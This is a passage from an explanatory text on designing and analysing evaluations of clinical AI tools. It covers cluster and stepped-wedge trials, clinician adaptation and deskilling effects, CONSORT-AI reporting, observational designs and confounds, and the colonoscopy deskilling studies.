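If the patients' outcomes were independent, the variance would be s² ÷ m. The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which clustering raises the number of patients the study needs. With 90 patients per clinician, an ICC of only 0.0056 gives a design effect of 1 + 89 × 0.0056, or 1.5, so the study needs 50% more patients. An ICC of 0.02, which is still small, gives 1 + 89 × 0.02, or 2.8, so the study needs nearly three times as many patients as it would without clustering.

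Dividing the number of patients by the design effect shows how many unrelated patients the study is worth:

| Clinicians × patients each | Total patients | Worth, at ICC 0.0056 | Worth, at ICC 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 90 | 9,000 | 6,000 | 3,200 |
| 200 × 45 | 9,000 | 7,200 | 4,800 |
| 100 × 180 | 18,000 | 9,000 | 3,900 |
| 200 × 90 | 18,000 | 12,000 | 6,500 |
| 100 × any number | No limit | At most 17,900 | At most 5,000 |

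At an ICC of 0.02, doubling the patients per clinician adds about 700 to the study's effective sample size, while doubling the clinicians adds about 3,200. Extra patients only improve the estimate of their own clinician's rate, but the aim is to estimate the rate across clinicians in general. As the number of patients per clinician grows, each clinician's contribution to the effective sample size approaches a limit of 1 ÷ ICC, which is 50 here.

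Clinicians also see different numbers of patients, which increases the required sample size further. If those numbers vary with a standard deviation equal to 60% of their average, the m in the formula becomes m × (1 + 0.6²). For an average of 90 patients per clinician and an ICC of 0.02, the design effect rises from 2.8 to 3.4.

In the treatment-error example, contamination multiplied the number of patients needed by 2.25, which is more than a design effect of 1.5 and less than one of 2.8. If the only aim is to detect some effect, randomising patients can therefore require a smaller sample than randomising clinicians, even when contamination is heavy. But contamination also biases the estimated effect, while clustering only widens its confidence interval. A team that wants to know how much the tool helps should usually randomise clinicians, even if that takes more patients. It can estimate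 the ICC from last year's records of the same clinicians.

### Wards, clinics and stratifying by site

Some tools, such as sepsis alerts, are used by every nurse and doctor on a ward. Showing the alert to only half of them makes little sense if they look after the same patients. Kagiyama, Tokodi and colleagues (2025) suggest in *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, that randomising whole facilities may reduce contamination.

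Randomising larger units can also prevent competition for scarce resources from distorting the result. Wang and Baiocchi give the example of a tool that leads clinicians to move more patients to intensive care, where beds are limited. If patients in the tool group take beds that comparison patients would otherwise have had, the comparison group does worse and the tool looks better than it is. Contamination usually makes a tool look less useful, so a trial with both problems could overstate or understate the tool's benefit.

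Randomising clinics can greatly reduce the effective sample size. If 9,000 patients come from 16 clinics, each clinic has an average of about 560. Even if the intracluster correlation (ICC) were only 0.0056, the design effect would be 4.1, and the study would be as informative as one with about 2,200 independent patients. At an ICC of 0.02, that number would fall to about 740. With eight clinics in each group, most of the well-staffed ones could also easily end up in the same group by chance.

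A team that randomises clinicians from several sites should do so separately within each site, which statisticians call stratifying. Suppose two clinics have ten clinicians each, the tool has no effect, and 4% of patients at one clinic and 10% at the other have a complication. If a computer picks ten of the 20 clinicians to use the tool without regard to clinic, there is an 18% chance that seven or more will come from the same clinic. With a seven-to-three split, the complication rate would be 5.8% in one group and 8.2% in the other. Picking five clinicians from each clinic prevents this imbalance.

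Stratifying doesn't guarantee equal numbers of patients, because clinicians work different hours. At one clinic in the Kenyan trial, 329 patients saw clinicians who had the tool and only 24 saw clinicians who didn't. The analysis therefore also has to compare patients within the same site.

### Switching wards on one group at a time

A hospital often can't or won't leave half its wards without a tool it has already bought. In a stepped-wedge trial, every ward starts without the tool, and groups of wards switch to it at intervals, in random order, until all of them have it. Hospitals like this design because every ward gets the tool and because it fits the way they install software anyway.

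The weakness is that patients with the tool come, on average, from later months. In the invented example below, an alert prevents a fifth of deaths, but a bad season begins in March. Without the alert, the death rate would be 2% in the first period, 3% in the second and 4% in the third.

| | January–February | March–April | May–June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wards that switch in March | 2.0%, no alert | 2.4%, alert | 3.2%, alert |
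| Wards that switch in May | 2.0%, no alert | 3.0%, no alert | 3.2%, alert |

If every cell has the same number of patients, the average death rate is 2.9% with the alert and 2.3% without it, so the alert appears to increase deaths. The fair comparison is between wards in the same months, which is possible only in March–April. A real stepped-wedge trial has more steps and uses a statistical model to combine the comparisons, but the raw averages are still misleading.

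The Saudi sepsis trial shows how much the design of a stepped-wedge trial can matter. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) set out its protocol, and the results appeared in *JAMA* in 2025. The alert used a simple rule, not AI. It fired when a patient's record showed at least two of three signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state) within 12 hours. The result therefore can't show whether an AI score would help, but a stepped-wedge trial of an AI alert would face the same design problems.

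The *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* describes a trial that randomised 45 wards in five hospitals into nine groups of five. The plan had ten two-month periods. No ward could see the alert in the first period, and one more group switched to it in each later period. On the wards still waiting, the alert ran in the background with its output hidden. The trial began in October 2019, and COVID-19 arrived partway through. Some wards became intensive care units, and the researchers dropped the data from those months.

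Critical Care Reviews, a website that appraises trials, gives these figures:

| | Alert visible | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 29,442 | 30,613 |
| Died in hospital within 90 days | 937 (3.2%) | 961 (3.1%) |
| Had COVID-19 at admission | 11.8% | 5.2% |
| Had a weakened immune system | 22.7% | 15.8% |

Before adjustment, the risk of death was no different with the alert. After adjustment for calendar period and clustering by ward, it was 15% lower (relative risk 0.85, 95% interval 0.77 to 0.93), or about one death prevented for every 206 patients screened.

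Sensible Medicine's *Sepsis Screening Decreases Mortality. Well, not really* argues that the benefit is minuscule, and uses the crude rates to calculate that the alert prevented one death per 1,000 patients. But crude mortality was slightly higher with the alert, so the crude rates don't support that figure. They also mostly compare patients from 2019 and early 2020 with patients from late 2020 and early 2021, and the later patients were sicker. The adjusted result is at least an estimate of the alert's effect.

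The adjustment depends on the model's assumptions, though. The usual model for such trials assumes that every ward changed in the same way over time, which is doubtful when only some wards took COVID-19 patients. It also assumes that the alert worked as well in its first month on a ward as in its tenth. After adjustment with the same kind of model, emergency calls for cardiac arrest, new dialysis and infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often follows antibiotics, were also more common with the alert. A reader who accepts the drop in deaths can't dismiss these harms as artefacts of the modelling. Overall, the trial offers fair evidence that the alert saved some lives, but poor evidence of how many.

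### After the draw

Randomisation makes the groups alike at the time of assignment. When a team randomises clinicians or wards, most of the patients arrive later, and several things can make the groups differ after assignment.

Randomising clinicians can bias a trial if they choose which patients to enrol. Suppose 2% of patients with mild illness and 10% of those with serious illness get worse within two weeks, and the tool has no effect. Clinicians who have the tool find it most interesting in hard cases, so 30% of the patients they enrol are seriously ill, compared with 20% in the other group. As a result, 4.4% of patients will get worse in the group with the tool and 3.6% in the group without it, and the tool will seem harmful. To prevent this, the team can include every eligible patient automatically from the records. If patients must consent, someone who doesn't know the clinician's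 group should approach them before the consultation.

The same problem arises if researchers analyse only the patients for whom a tool gave an alert. In the Saudi trial, 14.6% of patients triggered the alert on wards where staff could see it and 17.6% on wards where they couldn't. Among patients who triggered it, 14.4% got intravenous fluids within 12 hours on wards with visible alerts and 6.8% on the others. The alert probably explains much of that gap, but randomisation did not create these two groups, so differences between the patients could explain some of it.

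Patients also move between clinicians. If a tenth of the patients in each group get the other group's care, the measured effect shrinks by a fifth. The standard approach, called intention to treat, is to accept this dilution and analyse all patients in the group to which they were randomly assigned. The Saudi researchers did this by counting each patient under the first ward that admitted them, even if the patient later moved. Agweyu and colleagues instead excluded 306 patients who saw clinicians from both groups. This avoids the dilution but can bias the comparison, because patients often see a second clinician when they are not getting better. If a tool changes how often that happens, exclusion removes different kinds of patients from the two groups.

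Excluding patients because of poor data is a particular danger with AI. Suppose each group has 1,000 patients with X-rays, 100 of them blurred. Clinicians miss a fracture in 20% of patients with blurred images and 5% of the others, or 6.5% overall, and the software makes no difference. If the software rejects blurred images and the team drops those patients, the tool group's rate falls to 5%. Nobody checks for blur in the comparison group, so its rate stays at 6.5% and the tool appears to cut missed fractures by 23%.

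The team can avoid this by checking everyone's image quality before randomisation, or by keeping patients with blurred images in the analysis. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) sets out CONSORT-AI, the reporting guideline for randomised trials of AI. Under CONSORT-AI, if staff collect the input data after randomisation, leaving a patient out because of those data counts as an exclusion from the analysis, not from enrolment. The trial's flow diagram therefore has to show these exclusions, so that readers can compare the numbers in the two groups.

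### Clinicians who change with use

Using an AI tool for one patient may change how the clinician uses it for the next, whereas drug trials can usually assume that one patient's tablet doesn't change how the next patient responds. A clinician who has seen a tool's advice 500 times may use it very differently from one seeing it for the first time. Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that separate these situations. Each compares clinicians on the same date, so that seasonal changes and changes in the patients aren't mistaken for effects of the tool.

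Suppose clinicians' diagnostic accuracy on a given date is as follows:

| Clinicians' history with the tool | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 70% |
| Use it today for the first time | 78% |
| Have used it for a long time | 74% |
| Used it for a long time and lost it today | 66% |

- The immediate effect compares first use with never having the tool: 78 − 70 = +8 points.
- The habituation effect compares long use with first use: 74 − 78 = −4 points.
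- The global effect compares long use with never having the tool: 74 − 70 = +4 points.
- The skilling effect compares clinicians who have just lost the tool with those who never had it: 66 − 70 = −4 points.

The global effect always equals the immediate effect plus the habituation effect, here 8 − 4 = 4. A short study would measure a gain of 8 points, but a hospital that kept the tool would gain only 4. When the software was down, its clinicians would do 4 points worse than if they had never used it. A colonoscopy study, discussed in the next section, raised this worry about lost skill.

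The immediate effect can change over time, for instance because the mix of patients changes. Suppose the tool added 5 points on the first day of the trial and now adds 4 for existing users, but would add 8 for a new user today. The immediate effect has grown by 3 points and habituation has taken away 4, so the overall effect has fallen by only 1.

A negative habituation effect can have different causes. Clinicians may have started to accept everything the tool suggests, or they may have stopped reading its suggestions. These problems call for different remedies, and Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing the clinicians to find out which it is. If the tool is harmful at first and beneficial later, the clinicians probably need practice with it before they use it on patients.

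Randomising decision by decision can't separate these effects, because every clinician soon has experience of working both with and without the tool. In the earlier example, if the tool is on for half of all patients and habits form in proportion to exposure, accuracy would settle at 76% with the tool (halfway between 78% and 74%) and 68% without it (halfway between 70% and 66%). The measured gain would be 8 points, twice the 4 points that the hospital would get from full adoption.

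The error can also go the other way. Wang and Baiocchi worked out its long-run size in three simple models of how clinicians adapt. The figures below come from their formulas, for a tool that is right in 80% of yes-or-no decisions, a trial that shows its output half the time, and fairly strong adaptation (a coefficient of 0.2 in each model, negative for alert fatigue).

| How clinicians adapt | Error in the measured effect on accuracy |
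|---|---|
| They follow the tool more and more, whether it is right or wrong | 6 points too low |
| They follow it less each time it turns out wrong | 1 point too high |
| They learn when it is right and when it isn't | 10 points too low |

In the top row, blind trust improves accuracy. The model assumes that clinicians are as likely to agree with the tool when it is wrong as when it is right, so following a tool that is right 80% of the time makes them more accurate. A trial that shows them only half the outputs measures only part of that gain. Real clinicians may give up correct judgments of their own as their trust grows, and the trial's error would then differ.

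A crossover trial, in which each clinician works for a period with the tool and a period without it in random order, has a similar weakness. It needs few clinicians because each one serves as their own comparison. But Kagiyama and colleagues warn that what clinicians learn may carry over permanently. A washout period, which lets a drug leave a patient's body between treatments, would not remove that learning. If each period in the example is long enough for habits to settle, clinicians who start with the tool score 74% and then 66%, while those who start without it score 70% and then 74%. The average is 74% with the tool and 68% without it, a gain of 6 points instead of 4. The extra 2 points arise because clinicians who lost the tool did worse than those who had not yet used it.

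Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of decision tools published between January 2023 and June 2026, 149 of them in medicine. In every trial, at least some people used the tool more than once, but only 51 trials (19%) dealt with adaptation. That count is approximate, because an AI research assistant screened the papers and extracted the data, and a single human reviewer corrected its work, changing 36 of its answers about adaptation. Three-quarters of the trials took place in laboratories or used written cases, where people often have little time to change their habits. Most trials (189) randomised decision-makers, while 52 randomised decisions and 11 randomised groups of decision-makers.

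### The double wedge

To measure all four effects, Wang and Baiocchi propose a stepped-wedge trial that also runs in reverse. Some clinicians have the tool throughout, some never have it, some get it on a random date and some lose it on a random date. On any date after the start, the team can compare clinicians who have always had the tool, those who have never had it, those who get it that day and those who lose it that day.

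This design estimates the global effect less precisely than an ordinary trial. With five periods, it has ten schedules: always, never, four starting dates and four stopping dates. If 100 clinicians are split equally, each schedule has ten, and by the last period only the 20 on the "always" and "never" schedules still contribute to the estimate. An ordinary trial with 50 clinicians in each group would use all 100, and its confidence interval for that period would be less than half as wide. Wang and Baiocchi calculate a better split than an equal one, but the share of clinicians who contribute still falls as the trial gets longer.

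Their simulations also show that removing the bias isn't always worth the loss of precision. When clinicians' trust in the tool grew over time, the double wedge needed at least about 175 clinicians to estimate the average global effect more accurately than randomising decisions did if adaptation was strong, and about 3,700 if it was weak. The median trial in their review had 89. A small trial that needs only a rough estimate of the overall benefit may therefore do better with the biased design, although it won't measure habituation or lost skill.

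A compromise is to randomise clinicians to work with or without the tool, then, for the last month only, randomly select half of those with the tool to lose it and half of those without it to get it. With 100 clinicians, this gives four groups of 25, one for each row of the accuracy table above. Until that month, all 100 contribute to the main result. Clinicians would have to agree in advance that they might lose the tool, and the team would need a plan for cases where someone believes a patient needs it.

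Wang and Baiocchi's framework assumes that the tool stays the same and gives one recommendation per decision. A chatbot that writes free text and remembers earlier conversations breaks both assumptions, because it adapts to the clinician as well. Wang and Baiocchi leave that problem to future work.

### What CONSORT-AI asks of a report

CONSORT-AI adds 14 items to the general checklist for reports of randomised trials. Liu and colleagues want authors to state what the tool is for, who should use it and what each site needed to run it, including any retraining on local data. Authors should state which version they used and whether it changed during the trial. They should explain how staff selected the input data, what happened when data were poor or missing, and how much skill users needed. They should also specify the tool's output and how it fed into decisions, for example the score above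 which a doctor would order a biopsy. Authors must report any analysis of the tool's errors or explain why they didn't do one, and say whether others can access the tool or its code.

Two reviews found very different levels of compliance with CONSORT-AI, the 2020 guideline for reporting trials of AI. *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions* covers 65 trials, and the median report met 90% of the guideline, although only ten said they had used it. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) examined 74 reports of trials of systems that generate text or other content. Nine cited CONSORT-AI, 17 fully reported the version of the system, and none fully reported how they handled poor input. Part of the difference between the reviews comes from Ko and colleagues' strict marking. For full credit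 on the version, a report also had to say whether earlier studies had tested the same one. But a hospital would need the missing details to find out whether the product on offer is the one in the trial. Ko and colleagues add that CONSORT-AI doesn't cover the instructions and settings that shape a language model's answers.

CONSORT-AI also has no item of its own on the unit of randomisation. The separate CONSORT extension for cluster trials covers this, and it calls for reporting the intracluster correlation coefficient for each main outcome so that teams planning later trials can use a measured value. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* recommends using the existing extensions until they are updated to match it. None of CONSORT-AI's 14 items covers whether the effect changed as clinicians got used to the tool, so a trial can meet all of them and report only the average effect over its whole length.

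## Comparing without randomisation, and the confounds that mislead

It may be too late to randomise if a hospital has already switched a tool on for everybody or a vendor has shipped it in an update. Some questions would take longer to answer than any trial a hospital could pay for, such as whether doctors can still read a scan without AI after working with it for ten years. A tool that saves a receptionist a minute and changes no treatment may not be worth a trial. Hansford, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies*, add that some decisions can't wait for a trial to finish.

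Teams are too quick to say they can't randomise, since a gradual rollout can become a stepped-wedge trial if the order is randomised. A team that doesn't randomise has to assume something about what would have happened without the tool. The designs below, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest, each make a different assumption. Each has a check that can show its assumption is false, but passing the check doesn't prove it true.

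### Before, after and the trend

The simplest design compares patients treated before the tool arrived with patients treated afterwards. It assumes nothing else affecting the outcome changed between the two periods. To test this, the team can pretend the tool arrived a year earlier and run the same comparison on the older records. If an effect appears when the tool was not yet in use, the real result is suspect too.

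HMP Global Learning Network reports on a 2026 conference study that compared colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel) from the "AI era" with earlier ones, after matching the patients on recorded characteristics. Between 6 and 36 months after the examination, 0.11% of the AI-era patients developed bowel cancer, compared with 0.21% of the earlier patients. Doctors found advanced adenomas, the growths closest to becoming cancer, in 0.19% of the AI-era patients and 0.13% of the earlier ones. So for every 10,000 patients, doctors found 6 more advanced growths and 10 fewer cancers appeared later. Even if all six growths would have become cancer within three years, finding them would explain only six of the ten fewer cancers. AI may also have helped doctors find some cancers during the examination, but better equipment or a shorter follow-up of the recent patients could produce the same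 result.

An interrupted time series uses many measurements before and after a tool is introduced, so it can allow for a trend. Suppose the share of fractures that a clinic misses is falling by 0.2 percentage points a month, from 8.0% in January to 7.0% in June, because new staff are gaining experience. In July the clinic switches on software that has no effect, and the fall continues to 5.8% in December. In a before-and-after comparison, the software appears to reduce the average from 7.5% to 6.3%. An interrupted time series extends the trend from the first six months, and because the later months lie exactly on that line, the estimated effect of the software is zero.

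This design assumes that the earlier trend would have continued. Six months of data can't reveal a yearly cycle, so a team needs at least a year or two of earlier records if the outcome varies with the season. The design also can't separate the tool's effect from that of anything else that began in July. One check is to plot a measure that the tool can't affect, such as the wait to see a nurse. If its trend also changes in July, something else happened at the clinic.

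### Sites that adopted and sites that didn't

In a difference-in-differences design, the team also measures results at sites without the tool. It subtracts the change at those sites from the change at the adopting sites, which removes the effect of anything that influenced both equally, such as a new national guideline. The two groups may start with different results, but the team assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the tool.

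Earlier data can expose a failure of that assumption. In this invented example, some hospitals buy a sepsis alert that does nothing, and the figures are deaths among patients with sepsis:

| | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that bought the alert | 10% | 10% | 13% | 10% (alert on) |
| Other hospitals | 9% | 9% | 9% | 9% |

Suppose some hospitals buy an alert because they had an unusually high death rate in the summer. By the autumn their death rate has fallen by 3 percentage points, while the rate at other hospitals is unchanged. Even if the alert does nothing, it appears to save three patients in every hundred, because the buyers' death rate would have fallen anyway. This is regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually bad result to be followed by a more ordinary one. The problem is visible once the spring figures are included, since the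 two groups moved together until the summer and separated before any hospital had the alert. The team should use a long baseline that leaves out the quarter that prompted the purchase. It would be better still to compare the buyers with hospitals that had an equally bad summer and bought nothing.

### Just above and just below an alert threshold

If a hospital sends an alert only when a risk score reaches 65, patients who score 64 and 66 are almost equally ill, but only one of them gets the alert. A regression discontinuity design compares such patients. It assumes that, without the alert, risk would rise smoothly with the score through 65. According to *Regression Discontinuity for Causal Effect Estimation in Epidemiology*, the difference in outcomes at the cutoff then estimates the alert's effect for patients near it. It doesn't estimate the effect for a patient who scores 90.

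Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, used this design with 9,938 patients at one academic hospital. The software recalculated each patient's score every 15 minutes and alerted the care team when it reached 65. At that threshold, the risk of an emergency team call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest was 10.4 percentage points lower with the alert. Hakimzada, a hospital doctor who reviewed the study, notes that deaths did not fall. The hospital also introduced a new way for nurses and doctors to work together alongside the alert, so the result reflects the combined effect of both.

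Another weakness is that Gallo and colleagues grouped patients by their highest score of the stay, up to the first emergency, and an alert can change how high a score goes. If staff treat a patient promptly at 66, the score may never rise further, while a patient who doesn't respond may reach 80. The group just above the alert threshold would then include too many patients who responded well, and the alert would look better than it is. Using every patient's score at a fixed time, such as the first morning on the ward, would avoid this. But some patients below the threshold that morning would cross it later and get an alert, which would make the comparison less clear.

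Two checks take little work. The team can compare patients on either side of the alert threshold on things the alert can't have changed, such as age and earlier illnesses. It can also count the patients at each score, because a surplus just above the threshold suggests someone is nudging scores. *Can routine assessment of older people's mental health lead to improved outcomes* describes a study in which staff contacted a participant's family doctor if a depression questionnaire gave a score of 10 or more. An assessor who wants help for someone who scored 9 can easily add a point. A score that software calculates from blood tests is harder to nudge.

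### Emulating a trial from records

Sometimes a team has only the records from a period when clinicians used the tool for some patients and not others. It can then use target trial emulation. The team writes the protocol for the randomised trial it would have liked to run, setting out who is eligible, what each group does, when follow-up starts and ends, and which outcome counts. It then matches each part of the protocol to the records and adjusts for recorded differences between the groups.

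To write the protocol, the team must choose a time zero, the moment when a patient becomes eligible, joins a group and enters follow-up. A poor choice can greatly distort the results. Suppose a sepsis alert fires for 1,000 patients and has no effect on anyone. Forty of them die within six hours. At a ward round six hours after the alert, doctors open it for half of the 960 survivors, and 48 patients in each half die later. An analyst who groups all the patients by whether their alert was opened will find 48 deaths among 480 patients (10%) and 88 among the other 520 (17%). Opening the alert seems to cut the death rate by two-fifths, but only because patients had to survive six hours to join the "opened" group. Epidemiologists call those hours immortal time. If follow-up starts at the ward round for everyone, both groups have a death rate of 10%.

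Errors like this are common. Hansford and colleagues cite a survey of 200 observational drug studies in which more than three-quarters had at least one avoidable bias from a badly chosen time zero. They also describe two analyses of a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. The one with immortal time gave a hazard ratio of 0.56, apparently a large benefit. The other emulated an actual trial and gave 1.12 (interval 0.96 to 1.28), which was compatible with the trial's result.

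If doctors open alerts at different times, no single ward round can serve as time zero. The analyst can instead enter two copies of each patient at the moment of the alert, one in each group, and stop following a copy once the patient's care no longer fits its group. Early deaths then count in both groups. Weights correct for differences between the copies that drop out and those that stay.

A related error is to study only established users. Clinicians who still use a tool after a year are mostly those it suits, because those it annoyed or misled have stopped. The comparison should start on the day each clinician first got the tool.

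The adjustment assumes that the records contain every important difference between the groups. This is a strong assumption, because databases rarely record things like a nurse's sense that a patient looks unwell. To test it, the team can pick something the tool can't have changed, such as the number of hospital admissions in the previous year, and leave it out of the adjustment. If the groups still differ on it after adjustment, they probably differ in other ways too. A well-run threshold comparison doesn't need such complete records, and can be more convincing than an emulation.

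The review *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* expresses "cautious optimism" about the method and finds it most useful when the records allow a close match to a trial. Only 35% of emulation studies have a plan registered in advance.

*Transparent Reporting of Observational Studies Emulating a Target Trial* (Cashin, Hansford and colleagues, 2025) sets out TARGET, a 21-item reporting guideline for such studies. Authors must describe the target trial, explain item by item how they matched it to their data, and state their assumptions, including which confounders they adjusted for. The guideline advises against the phrase "emulated trial" because readers may think the patients were randomised. It covers emulations of trials that randomise individuals, so it doesn't include guidance on clustering, which studies of whole clinics adopting a tool also have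 to explain.

### Seven confounds

Whichever design a team uses, the same few confounds tend to cause trouble.

| Confound | How it arises | How it shows in the data | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keener clinicians choose the tool | Careful or curious staff switch it on first | Users already did better than colleagues before the tool arrived | Compare everyone offered the tool with everyone not offered it |
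| Sicker patients trigger it | Alerts fire, or clinicians ask for advice, in hard cases | Patients with an output do worse than patients without one | Compare all eligible patients, whether or not the tool fired |
| Practice improves anyway | Staff gain experience and guidelines change | The outcome was improving before the start date | Model the earlier trend and add sites without the tool |
| Training arrives with the tool | The launch brings courses, checklists and coaches | Staff also improve at tasks the tool doesn't cover | Give the comparison sites the same training |
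| People know someone is watching | Staff take more care while researchers count errors | Gains start with the study, not the tool, and fade | Start measuring months earlier and watch both groups equally |
| Sites adopt after a bad period | A poor quarter prompts the purchase | Results worsen just before adoption, then return to normal | Use a long baseline without the bad quarter |
| More recording produces more diagnoses | The tool prompts staff to ask about or code a condition | Diagnoses jump on the start date, mostly in mild cases | Measure the outcome in every patient in the same way |

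The last of these can make treatment look more effective than it is. Suppose 1,000 people attend a clinic, 80 have a recorded diagnosis of depression and 40 of those recover, a rate of 50%. An intake tool then asks everyone about their mood and finds 40 milder cases, 32 of whom recover, as they would have without the tool. Now 72 of 120 diagnosed patients recover, or 60%, although the total number of people at the clinic who recover has not changed.

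### A useless tool that seems to work

Self-selected use deserves a full example because users and non-users are so easy to compare. Suppose 200 clinicians see 100 patients each. Half are careful and make an error with 6% of their patients, and the other half make one with 12%. A hospital group offers an AI tool to 100 of the clinicians, half of them careful, and the tool has no effect. Of the 50 careful clinicians with access, 40 use it, compared with only 10 of the other 50.

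| Group | Patients | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered the tool and used it | 5,000 | 360 | 7.2% |
| Offered the tool and didn't use it | 5,000 | 540 | 10.8% |
| Everyone offered the tool | 10,000 | 900 | 9.0% |
| Everyone not offered the tool | 10,000 | 900 | 9.0% |

Users make a third fewer errors than non-users, but error rates don't differ between clinicians with and without access, because both groups have the same mix of careful and less careful people.

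If the tool did cut users' errors by a quarter, their rate would fall from 7.2% to 5.4%. Comparing users with non-users would then suggest a reduction of 5.4 points, three times the true 1.8. Comparing groups with and without access would give 8.1% against 9.0%, a reduction of 0.9 points, which is the average benefit of offering the tool when half the staff use it. Dividing 0.9 by the 50% who used it gives the 1.8 points for users, provided that the offer affects patients only through use, which would not hold if everyone with access also went on a training course.

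Access to the tool must not depend on how good the clinicians are. If the best clinics ask for it first, comparing clinics with and without access replaces selection among clinicians with selection among clinics. Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, avoided this by randomising in clusters and studying the availability of the devices. That was sensible because the devices divided their users. Half of the study's survey respondents thought they gave too many false positives, according to the limbic's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*.

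### The Polish colonoscopy study

An adenoma is a growth in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist, the doctor who does the examination, finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with fewer cancers later.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined whether doctors find fewer adenomas in unassisted colonoscopies after they start working with AI. Between 25 November and 14 December 2021, four Polish centres installed software that marks suspected growths on the screen. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial, so from then on the date determined whether the software was on or off. The researchers compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before installation with those from the three months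 after. They left out the first 100 procedures at each centre after installation, when doctors were still getting used to the tool. All 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Before AI | After AI arrived, on days without it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 points |
| Centre 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
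| Centre 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
| Centre 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |
| All | 226 of 795 (28.4%) | 145 of 648 (22.4%) | −6.0 |

The 95% interval for the overall drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, and adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result. On days with AI, doctors found adenomas in 186 of 734 patients, or 25.3%.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors came to rely on the software and searched less attentively without it. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when AI was on. In an interview in The Hospitalist, Budzyń and Romańczyk said the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior". If they are right, the drop is a real-life example of what Wang and Baiocchi call the skilling effect. Earlier randomised trials would then have exaggerated the benefit of AI if their doctors worked both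 with and without it. In the Polish data, AI seems to add 2.9 points when one compares days with and without it after installation, but detection with AI was 3.1 points lower than before AI was installed.

### Rival explanations

The patients changed at almost the same time. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free slots for people on their waiting lists. Diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Patients from a waiting list may have been less likely to have an adenoma. The later patients were younger (a median of 59, down from 62), though a larger share were men, who have more adenomas. The age adjustment only separated patients under 60 from the rest. Adenoma detection was 15% in the younger group and 36% in the older one, so age probably matters a good deal within each group. The reason for the examination was unknown for 37%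 of patients.

A change in patients would explain the figures as well as a loss of skill would. Doctors' unaided performance may have fallen by 6 points, with AI restoring 2.9 of them. Or their skill may have stayed the same while the new patients had fewer adenomas, which lowered the rate by 6 points, and AI added 2.9. Both explanations predict 28.4%, 22.4% and 25.3%, so the study can't show which is correct.

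Workload is a weaker alternative explanation than it first appears. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that doctors were hurried or tired because the number of procedures had nearly doubled. But the count covers only diagnostic colonoscopies, and the doctors had stopped doing screening ones, so their total work may have grown much less. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which would have settled the question.

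In most hospitals, doctors might leave the software off for easy cases, so an evaluator would also ask which procedures were done without it. In Poland, whether the software was used depended on the date of the procedure, which largely removes that concern.

The drop also varied widely between doctors. The five female endoscopists went from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the 14 male ones from 25.2% to 22.4%, so the five women account for about two-thirds of the fall. The main test treated the 1,443 colonoscopies as independent, and the regression assumed that AI affected every doctor equally. With so few doctors and such different changes, the published interval is too narrow. Regression to the mean could explain why the two centres with the highest rates fell furthest, but it doesn't explain the fall in the average of all four, because the centres weren't selected for high starting rates.

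Even if AI caused the drop, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Osmani doubted that a doctor with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought a change of habit was possible. A reminder might restore a habit, but a lost skill needs retraining. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued in a letter to the journal that doctors move their attention to other tasks when a tool reliably takes one over. They recommended that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately, and schedule regular practice with it switched off. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their own work as "hypothesis-generating" and called for rigorous trials.

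### Later evidence

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which is quicker to record than an adenoma because it needs no laboratory report.

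| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting gain or loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio for the last period against the first was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The interval excludes a fall as large as the one in the Polish study (odds ratio 0.69) but allows a fall of about 5 points. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using the AI entirely, whereas the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the tool is gone.

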